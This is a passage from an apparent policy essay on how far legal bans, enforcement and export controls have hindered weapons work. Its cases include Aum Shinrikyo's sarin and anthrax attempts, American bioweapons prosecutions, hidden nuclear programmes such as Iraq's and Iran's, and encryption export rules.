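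A ban also lets the police act early. Offences of possession, attempt and conspiracy allow an arrest while a group is still buying equipment, whereas the law of murder is of little use until somebody has been killed or nearly killed. But early arrests depend on somebody noticing the group and the police taking the report seriously. In 2012 Glendon Scott Crawford, an industrial mechanic in New York State, began asking for money to build a radiation device for killing Muslims. He approached Jewish organisations, which reported him. FBI agents posed as backers and arrested him in 2013, before he had a working device, and a judge later sentenced him to 30 years. He would have been much harder to find if he had been more discreet and had used his own money.

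Suppliers are easier to reach than builders because they have an address, a business to lose and experience of what customers normally buy. American law therefore punishes anyone who sends a select agent to a person they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. Carriers can also help. According to UNODA, the freight company DHL checks its shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists. These checks work best when an item has few sellers and few uses. They worked poorly against Khan's orders for ordinary industrial parts.

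The least visible effect is on people who would never consider breaking the law. A company cannot raise money, insure a building, recruit engineers or sell a product if the work is a crime. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges in 1960, and neither would have considered doing it in secret. A ban removes all such firms at once, along with nearly everyone who wants a normal career. Whoever is left must recruit from people prepared to commit a serious crime, few of whom will be among the best in the field. I suspect nobody can measure this effect, because it consists of companies that no one founded, but it may well be the largest of the four.

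### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. It ran the most serious documented private weapons programme. Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, from court records and interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

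Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan and many more in Russia. More than a thousand had given it their property and lived in its compounds. In 1995 the staff of a US Senate committee put its assets at over a billion dollars. Other estimates are much lower, but money was never the main obstacle. Aum also found scientists among its believers.

Aum Shinrikyo turned to biological weapons in 1990, after its candidates had lost badly in a general election. Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, led the work. The group tried botulinum toxin and then anthrax, and attacked targets in and around Tokyo several times without hurting anybody, as far as anyone knows. In the summer of 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of a building it owned in the city. *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi et al., 2004) reports that neighbours complained about the smell,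 and that local officials collected a sample of fluid and stored it. A laboratory tested the sample for anthrax only years later, and the strain turned out to be one that vets use as a vaccine.

The cult's chemical programme was more successful. Masami Tsuchiya, a trained organic chemist, had made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin by the end of 1993. The cult then built a plant to produce tons of it, but the plant leaked and never ran properly. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, aiming at judges hearing a land case against the cult. Eight people died, one of them after fourteen years. On 20 March 1995 members attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

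Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons were more accessible than biological ones to a group like Aum. Endo had trained on viruses but was trying to grow bacteria. Asahara kept him in charge because he was loyal, and Saddam Hussein and the South African programme chose their managers in much the same way. Aum could not advertise for a better bacteriologist, so its lack of access to ordinary skilled staff probably did hinder it, although the cult's secrecy and strange beliefs would have put most of them off anyway.

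The police missed many clues. In November 1989 Aum members murdered a lawyer who was acting against the cult, along with his wife and baby son. A cult badge lay in the family's flat, but the local police did not pursue it seriously. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators spent months suspecting a resident who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. In July 1994 people living near the sarin plant complained of fumes. Police chemists found traces of sarin in the soil that autumn, but police still did not raid the site. Each prefecture had its own police force, which made it hard to connect crimes across prefectures, and officers were nervous about appearing to persecute a registered religion.

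Japanese law also had a gap, because making sarin was not in itself a crime. Japan had signed the treaty banning chemical weapons but not yet ratified it, and parliament closed the gap only in April 1995, a month after the subway attack. The police's unwillingness to investigate mattered more than the gap. They had three murders to investigate. Japan had also outlawed biological weapons in 1982, when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and that law did nothing to hinder Endo.

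Even so, weak enforcement had some effect. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of Aum remarkably lax but find that fear of a raid repeatedly disrupted the cult's work. On 1 January 1995 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that traces of sarin had been found near the cult's compound. Aum's leaders panicked, destroyed most of their stock and hid the plant behind a fake shrine. When they learned in March that a police search was imminent, they ordered the subway attack as a diversion, and the chemists had to make a new batch in a hurry. It was impure, which probably saved many lives. The threat of a raid therefore weakened the attack, but it may also have been why the attack happened that week.

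Prosecutors eventually charged nearly 200 members. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve others in 2018.

### Whom American prosecutors have charged

Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post in May 1995. He told the supplier that he ran a laboratory. When he called to complain about the slow delivery, the staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities, who found the vials unopened in his car. Possessing plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying to the supplier. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation.

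Congress reacted in the Antiterrorism Act of 1996, which required the health department to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The Act also made it a crime to attempt or threaten an offence under the biological weapons law. In 1998 the FBI arrested Harris again near Las Vegas, on a tip that he was carrying anthrax for use as a weapon. The material was a harmless vaccine, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

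In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a respected plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to look for them. He signed a statement saying he had probably destroyed them by accident, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. Some concerned the vials and the shipping of samples, but most concerned drug-company money he had allegedly kept from the university. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the charges about plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Only three of these involved plague, all from one package he had sent to Tanzania without the right permit and labels. He went to prison for two years, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

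Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, the ambulance crew noticed laboratory equipment in the house. The FBI searched the house, and a grand jury considered charges under the biological weapons law. But the bacteria were harmless, and the jury instead indicted Kurtz for mail and wire fraud because Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered about $250 worth of them for him. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence and paid a $500 fine. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz because the indictment did not describe a crime.

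No one showed that any of the three had built or planned to build a weapon. Harris was the only one who looked dangerous, and an attentive supplier stopped him before Congress passed the rule that would have covered his case. The other two prosecutions mainly made lawful researchers afraid of the FBI.

Prosecutors have used the biological weapons law against some people who intended harm, usually with ricin, a poison from castor beans. In 1995 two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota became the first people convicted under it, after one member's wife took the poison to the sheriff. In 2014 James Everett Dutschke received 25 years for posting ricin letters to President Obama and others. These were amateurs, and ricin in an envelope is a poor way to kill many people. But the cases show that the police sometimes find such projects early, generally because someone close to the suspect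 reports them.

The most revealing nuclear arrests have come from undercover operations. In 2010 prosecutors accused Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had once worked at Los Alamos, of offering to help Venezuela build a bomb. The charges included conspiring to take part in developing an atomic weapon. His Venezuelan contact was actually an FBI agent, and Venezuela's government was not involved. He pleaded guilty to other charges and was sentenced to five years in prison. In January 2025 Takeshi Ebisawa, whom prosecutors described as a leader in the Japanese mafia, admitted trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar, including a sample of weapons-grade plutonium. His buyer was also an undercover agent. Buyers and sellers in this market both have to worry that the other party works for the police.

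### What the rules cost lawful research

The anthrax letters of 2001 made laboratories nervous before the new rules took effect. Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection it had kept for decades, because guarding it had become expensive and worrying. The FBI had agreed, though some scientists later said the samples might have helped the investigation.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the wider damage. They collected papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus from before and after the new laws, counted the authors and institutions, and mapped who wrote with whom. For comparison, they used papers on a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent.

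The study found little sign of the collapse that many scientists had predicted. The number of papers on Ebola and anthrax rose after 2002, new researchers entered both fields, and more institutions worked together. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for some of the anthrax research. Authors also left both fields faster than before, which did not happen in research on the comparison bacterium.

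The large change was in cost, with each paper on these two pathogens taking roughly two to five times as much US research funding as before. Some of the increase must have come from locks, background checks, inspections and paperwork. But the government was also rapidly increasing biodefence funding in the same years, and a field that grows so fast usually gets less from each extra dollar. Some grants paid for buildings and vaccines, which don't appear in a count of papers. The comparison bacterium had neither the new rules nor the surge in funding, so comparing against it cannot separate their effects. The two-to-fivefold increase is best read as an upper range for what the law itself added to the cost.

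That drawback may be acceptable for work on a few dozen organisms in a limited number of laboratories, but it would be very large for a technology that most of the economy uses.

### Was it the law or the difficulty?

Aum comes close to a natural experiment, because the same leader, with the same money and under the same inattentive police, tried both biological and chemical weapons. The cult failed with biological weapons, which were illegal, but succeeded with chemical weapons, which were legal to make. The ban on biological weapons doesn't explain this difference, because no officer enforced it. The biological programme failed because the work was too difficult for the cult's biologist, whereas its chemist was good enough for his task.

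A single cult is thin evidence, and the law may be part of the reason capable people stay out of such groups. But Aum's recruits had joined for religious reasons, and several of its best scientists went on to commit murder when Asahara told them to, so the prospect of prison probably would not have deterred them.

Technical difficulty does not prevent simpler attacks. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home in a county election. They made 751 people ill, and none died. Health officials blamed careless food handlers, and the truth came out a year later only because the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. The attack was easy and the chance of getting caught was low, yet very few groups have copied it, probably because very few want to.

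Aum was interested in nuclear weapons too. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium, and a senior member's notebook contained a question about the price of a Russian warhead. Nothing came of either. The law is part of what makes a bomb hard to build, because it keeps the material guarded and the sellers watched. The ban on private bomb-building adds little to that difficulty, and private groups built no bombs when the penalty was five years in prison either.

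As a technology gets easier to build, the law becomes almost the only barrier to private builders, and it depends on the police finding them in time. The police raided Aum Shinrikyo's compound two days after its attack on the Tokyo subway, although neighbours had been complaining about fumes for eight months.

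## When a state's project goes into hiding, does it succeed?

A government can usually hide a weapons project for some years, but seldom until the weapon is ready. Other governments found out about all seven hidden nuclear programmes compared below, but three still produced a bomb because nobody who knew was willing or able to stop them. In an older case, Germany's hidden work between the world wars kept skills alive until a later government could use them openly.

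### Germany after Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied Germany tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors stayed in the country until January 1927. The German army and navy responded by moving some of the forbidden work abroad.

The army went to Soviet Russia, which was out of the inspectors' reach. The Soviets were as isolated as the Germans and wanted German technology. From 1925 the army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, which trained about 120 fighter pilots and tested new aircraft. A tank school near Kazan taught a few dozen German officers and tested prototypes that German firms had disguised as tractors. At a third site, near the Volga, German and Soviet specialists tested chemical weapons.

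In 1922 German shipyards, with the German navy's secret support, set up a design office in the Netherlands called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. It designed submarines for foreign customers, including Finland, Spain and Turkey, and Germans took part in the trials. A boat for Finland became the model for the first new German submarines. Germany commissioned one in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let it have submarines.

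The hidden work preserved designers, instructors and test results, but it did not produce large forces or many weapons. The flying school trained 120 fighter pilots in eight years, too few for an air force, and without large orders German industry did not learn to build tanks in quantity. In September 1939 the navy had 57 submarines, about half of them small coastal boats. Germany also had to share what it learned with the Soviet Union, its host, whose officers trained at the same schools. The arrangement ended in 1933, when Soviet relations with the new Nazi government broke down.

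The programme did not stay secret either. In December 1926 *The Manchester Guardian* described the dealings with the Soviet Union, a Social Democratic leader attacked them in parliament, and the German government fell. The Allies did very little in response, and their inspectors left the next month. Germany's programme survived mainly because the states that could have enforced the treaty chose not to.

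### Seven hidden nuclear programmes

The dates in this table are approximate, because most of them come from what governments later admitted or what intelligence services chose to publish.

| State | Years hidden from other governments | How they found out | Did it reach a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 1957–60 for the reactor | American intelligence identified the reactor | Yes, by about 1967, though Israel has never confirmed it |
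| South Africa | 1971–77 | A Soviet satellite photographed a test site | Yes, in 1979; it later dismantled its weapons |
| Iraq | 1981–91 | Inspectors and a defector after the Gulf War | No |
| Libya | 1970s–2003, with interruptions | Spies inside Khan's network, then a diverted ship | No |
| Syria | About 2001–07 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of a reactor | No |
| North Korea | A few years around 1980 for the reactor; late 1990s–2002 for enrichment | Satellites, inspectors' samples and intelligence on purchases | Yes; first test in 2006 |
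| Iran | Mid-1980s–2002; a second plant until 2009 | An exile group, then Western intelligence | No weapon that outsiders know of |

The three states that got the bomb had all drawn foreign attention years earlier. The United States sent visitors to Israel's reactor at Dimona through most of the 1960s, but the Israelis controlled what they saw, and in 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing. South Africa called off a test in 1977 after both superpowers objected, then went on building. North Korea froze its plutonium work under a 1994 agreement with Washington that collapsed in 2002. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so bombing the reactor would have risked a war.

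The political scientist Vipin Narang explains this pattern in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) by separating states that rely on hiding from states that build a bomb while a powerful ally shields them from the consequences. He puts Israel, Pakistan and North Korea in the second group, and all three succeeded. The United States protected Israel and Pakistan, and China protected North Korea. South Africa is the only hider he counts as a success. Hiding is also slow, because a government that fears discovery has to put secrecy ahead of speed.

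This record is poor partly because of which states choose to hide. A state with a strong protector or a large industrial base has less need to hide, so those that do include many that would have struggled anyway. Libya, for example, would probably have failed even if nobody had been monitoring it.

### Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq?

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Iraq had asked for a type much better at making plutonium, and France had refused. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up, in a raid that lasted less than two minutes.

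Many American officials have since credited the raid with preventing an Iraqi bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), thinks they are wrong. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. An official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, estimated that it might produce enough for one bomb every four years. The US Congressional Research Service thought one bomb's worth would more likely take ten to thirty years. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and IAEA inspectors came every few weeks. Misusing the reactor would also have consumed so much fuel that France, the supplier, would have noticed and cut off deliveries.

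After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

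*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The article describes Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in a USC Dornsife commentary on the raid). The later programme was also grossly inefficient, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapons capability.

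Reiter dates the order to build a bomb to December 1979, before the raid. His source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Several colleagues and inspectors have challenged Hamza's truthfulness, so Braut-Hegghammer's account is probably more reliable on this point. But Saddam's public remark in 1975 shows that he already had the ambition.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's case for the raid the best argued. Tamsett argues that Iraq had no bomb in 1991 because losing the reactor pushed it into uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a CIA assessment from June 1983, gives him some support. It says the raid had eliminated Iraq's short-range options for getting bomb material until it could rebuild. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes a far more productive reactor than most experts did, and that Iraqi scientists in 1991 still had serious problems with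 the weapon itself, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb as well.

The US State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in August 1981 that Israel's bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

The dispute depends on what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, and no document can settle that. Reiter's view seems more persuasive to me because the raid closed a route that foreigners watched every day, and Iraq moved to one that nobody was watching. But good inspections might eventually have driven Iraq into secret work too, so the raid may only have made the hidden programme start earlier. Any delay from the raid proved valuable because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that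 followed. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that without that war Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

### What everyone missed in Iraq

Two years after Saddam's order to Jafar, the CIA still saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. Its analysts expected Iraq to be more secretive after the raid, but they were looking for another reactor. They wrote that an Iraqi bomb depended on a foreign supplier providing a reactor fairly soon. Iraq was turning to enrichment instead. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium before 1949.

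The IAEA's inspectors missed it as well, although they regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research centre where the reactor had stood. They checked the material Iraq had declared, but in practice they could not look into the other buildings there, some of which housed secret work. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

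The inspectors succeeded only after Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers. Even then, Iraqi officials denied a team access to sites in June 1991. Photographs in IAEA (1992) show what the inspectors eventually found, including huge magnet parts for an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Western analysts had paid little attention to the method because they thought it obsolete.

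Iraq continued to understate what it had done, according to FAS. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then invited the inspectors back to hear what it had withheld. The IAEA reported that this included a crash programme started shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The inspectors eventually disarmed Iraq. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the agency removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material and found no indication that Iraq had made a bomb.

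### Iran, from Natanz to the strikes

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic, announced that the government was building secret nuclear sites. One was an enrichment plant at Natanz, based on the centrifuges that Khan had sold to Iran. The IAEA's inspectors then found Iran in breach of its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and years of negotiation led to an agreement in 2015 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

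In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the agency about it only days earlier, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence already knew. So outsiders found both plants before either had enriched any uranium. The few years' warning gave other governments time to negotiate, though it did not end the programme.

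Exposure also seems to have changed what Iran did. In 2007 American intelligence judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, while enrichment continued in the open. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, disputes this, relying on half a ton of files that Israeli agents took from an Iranian warehouse in January 2018. The IAEA took a middle position in 2015. It found that the organised effort had ended by 2003 and that some work had continued, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009.

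The 2015 agreement limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67 per cent and gave inspectors extensive access. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran kept to the limits for a while, then abandoned them one by one until it was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent. Weapons need about 90 per cent, which takes little further enrichment to reach from 60.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duties, and Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the war ended two days later. No inspector has ever seen the new plant. Its exact location is still unconfirmed, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026).

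President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has not been able to check. Its inspectors had worked in Iranian facilities almost every day before the war. Afterwards the agency withdrew them, and Iran suspended cooperation. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade uranium*). They had to rely on commercial satellite images for the bombed sites. The images showed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026), but the agency could not tell the purpose of any activity at the enrichment sites.

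A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. The fighting wound down in April. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors visited Bushehr that month, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they had no access to other facilities.

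In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency could no longer verify the condition or whereabouts of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the 60 per cent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved from the Isfahan area, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, which is different from finding that it has.

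In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief that discussed an attack on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer warned that bombing a state that could already produce bomb material might speed up its work on a weapon, drive that work underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. Outsiders have since lost sight of Iran's programme. Nothing public shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and the strikes may have delayed the programme by years, but the agency best placed to measure the delay lost its access because of them.

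### Wrong in both directions

American intelligence has sometimes missed foreign nuclear programmes and sometimes overestimated them. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount catalogued the errors in a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), and later in a journal article. They report that the United States exaggerated the progress of some countries and underrated that of others.

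Iraq is an example of each. The CIA missed its programme in the 1980s, and in 2002 American agencies claimed that Iraq was rebuilding it, when it had been decaying since 1991. The first error probably contributed to the second, because analysts had learned from it that a lack of evidence about Iraq proved very little.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of India's and Argentina's nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. In 1965 British intelligence thought India could test a bomb within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which overstated India's ability. In 1969 it told ministers to expect six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale one underground, but added that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice. Britain did not get months of warning before India's underground test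 in May 1974. The study concludes that agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race between rivals, and that more information about a government's intentions did not automatically make estimates more accurate.

A researcher writing on Good Authority, a political science site, is more favourable, and calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, though continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. The high figure is compatible with the failures in Iraq. If most of the countries an agency studies are not building a bomb, it can be right about nearly all of them and still miss the few that are.

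### Why slow projects are easier to catch

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. If outsiders have the same chance, p, of discovering it in each year, the chance that it stays hidden for t years is (1 − p)^t, and the chance that it is discovered within that time is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If p is 0.2, the chance of discovery is 36 per cent for a two-year project and 79 per cent for a seven-year one.

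The values of p below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Seven years is the average Hymans found for successful bomb programmes launched before 1970, and seventeen years is the average for those launched after.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Found within 2 years | Found within 7 years | Found within 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 36% | 79% | 98% |

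Long projects are easier to detect because each year brings more foreign purchases, more building work that satellites can photograph and more employees who might defect. A hidden data centre might take only two years to build, which would leave far less time to notice it. The chance of detection in any given year also varies with the technology, and is lower for work like Biopreparat's that can pass for ordinary laboratory research.

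The formula assumes that each year is independent of the last, which is doubtful. The same agencies look each year, often with the same assumptions, so analysts watching for a reactor in the third year will probably still be watching for one in the fourth. If half of all hidden projects had a 40 per cent chance of discovery each year and the other half had none, the average chance in the first year would still be 20 per cent. But after seven years outsiders would have found only 49 per cent of the projects, instead of 79 per cent, because nearly all the projects still hidden would be ones they could not detect.

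The error can also be in the opposite direction. Outsiders watch a state more closely after catching it hiding a site, so Iran had a harder time hiding Fordow than Natanz. One discovery can also expose several programmes, as the discovery of the Libyan shipment exposed those of Khan's other customers.

Discovery is also of little use if it comes too late. If other governments need three years to agree on sanctions or negotiate a deal, they must discover a seven-year project in its first four years to have enough time. At p = 0.2, the chance of that is 59 per cent.

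They may also decide not to act. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that attacks are relatively rare. Braut-Hegghammer's brief counts only three targeted attacks up to 2011: in occupied Norway during the Second World War, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The United States considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War but decided against it. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, who expected North Korea to send its army south if its reactor were attacked.

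Of the states in the table, Syria was the easiest to stop because it had only one reactor, not yet running, and, as far as outsiders know, no other route to a bomb. Israel destroyed the reactor in one night. The Syrian government denied that the reactor had ever existed, so it had no public reason to retaliate.

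## What happened when commercial technology was put on the US munitions list?

Putting commercial products on the munitions list delayed some of America's rivals but cost American companies sales. In the two best-known cases, encryption software and communications satellites, the government later removed most of the products from the list. Encryption software spread despite the control because anyone could copy it. Satellites can't be copied that way, but European firms already knew how to build them and learned to sell them as free of controlled American parts.

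### What the list does

The United States Munitions List covers arms and military equipment. Under the Arms Export Control Act, in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, the President decides what goes on the list, and nobody outside the government may export a listed item without a licence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In the 1990s, when most of the events below took place, the maximum prison term was ten years.

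A company may develop a listed product and sell it in the United States, but manufacturers must register with the government. The definition of an export is also broad. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials have applied the export rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might be in the audience.

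The State Department runs the munitions list, and the Commerce Department runs the list for dual-use goods. In 1969 Congress recommended that Commerce consider whether foreign buyers could get the same goods elsewhere. Under the arms law, officials must weigh whether an export might contribute to an arms race, a war or terrorism, but the listed factors don't include lost trade or foreign competition. A product with mainly civilian buyers therefore does much worse on the munitions list than on the Commerce list.

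### A discovery made twice

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the advanced work on ciphers. Sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so somebody had to deliver it in advance. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that handling these keys was a problem for the armed forces, and that everyone, including him, thought it was unavoidable.

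Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper learns nothing even though the two callers share no secret. He realized that written messages could, in principle, have the same protection, and proved it in a secret report in January 1970, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards.

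Williamson later devised a simpler scheme. Two people openly agree on a base x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by q. The other picks a secret b and sends the remainder for xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder for xᵃᵇ, which they use as a key. If x is 3, q is 17, a is 4 and b is 7, they send each other 13 and 11, and both arrive at 4. An eavesdropper who sees 13 and 11 has to work out a or b. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer when q has hundreds of digits.

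Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published essentially the same scheme in November 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the method now called RSA, which Ellis considered a variant of Cocks's. Neither group had received leaked information. British secrecy had kept Cocks's method from the public for less than three and a half years. GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

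Public-key cryptography was harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb, because a programmer who knew the idea could implement it without plutonium or huge plants.

### Warnings, secrecy orders and a truce

The first American response was clumsy. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium with papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went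 ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the speakers, and the government took no action.

In 1978 the government used a different law, which lets the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device. He learned that he could go to prison for two years if he described it to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After loud protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' order in October.

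NSA officials disagreed about whether the scrambler was worth hiding. According to an agency history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), neither the agency's researchers nor its communications security staff wanted to classify it. One official wrote that so much similar work was public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The agency's operations directorate argued for secrecy anyway.

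Under the voluntary arrangement that followed, researchers could send the NSA their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and were free to ignore its advice. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors both times. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

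The truce probably worked because the field was so small. A few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could meet those conditions. The agency feared that a "blockbuster" paper might be published despite the truce, though the two most important ones had come out before it.

### PGP and the end of the encryption controls

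The government had more power over products than over papers. In the mid-1990s, most encryption with a key longer than 40 bits was still on the munitions list. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The times in the table are calculated for a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second, about as fast as one the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998 for under $250,000.

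| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key | Export rule in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Usually allowed |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | Munitions licence, with some exceptions |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years | Munitions licence |

The 56-bit key length was the US government's standard for unclassified data. American firms that wanted to sell software abroad without a munitions licence had to offer much weaker encryption. In 1995 a French student broke the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser encryption in eight days, using about 120 computers.

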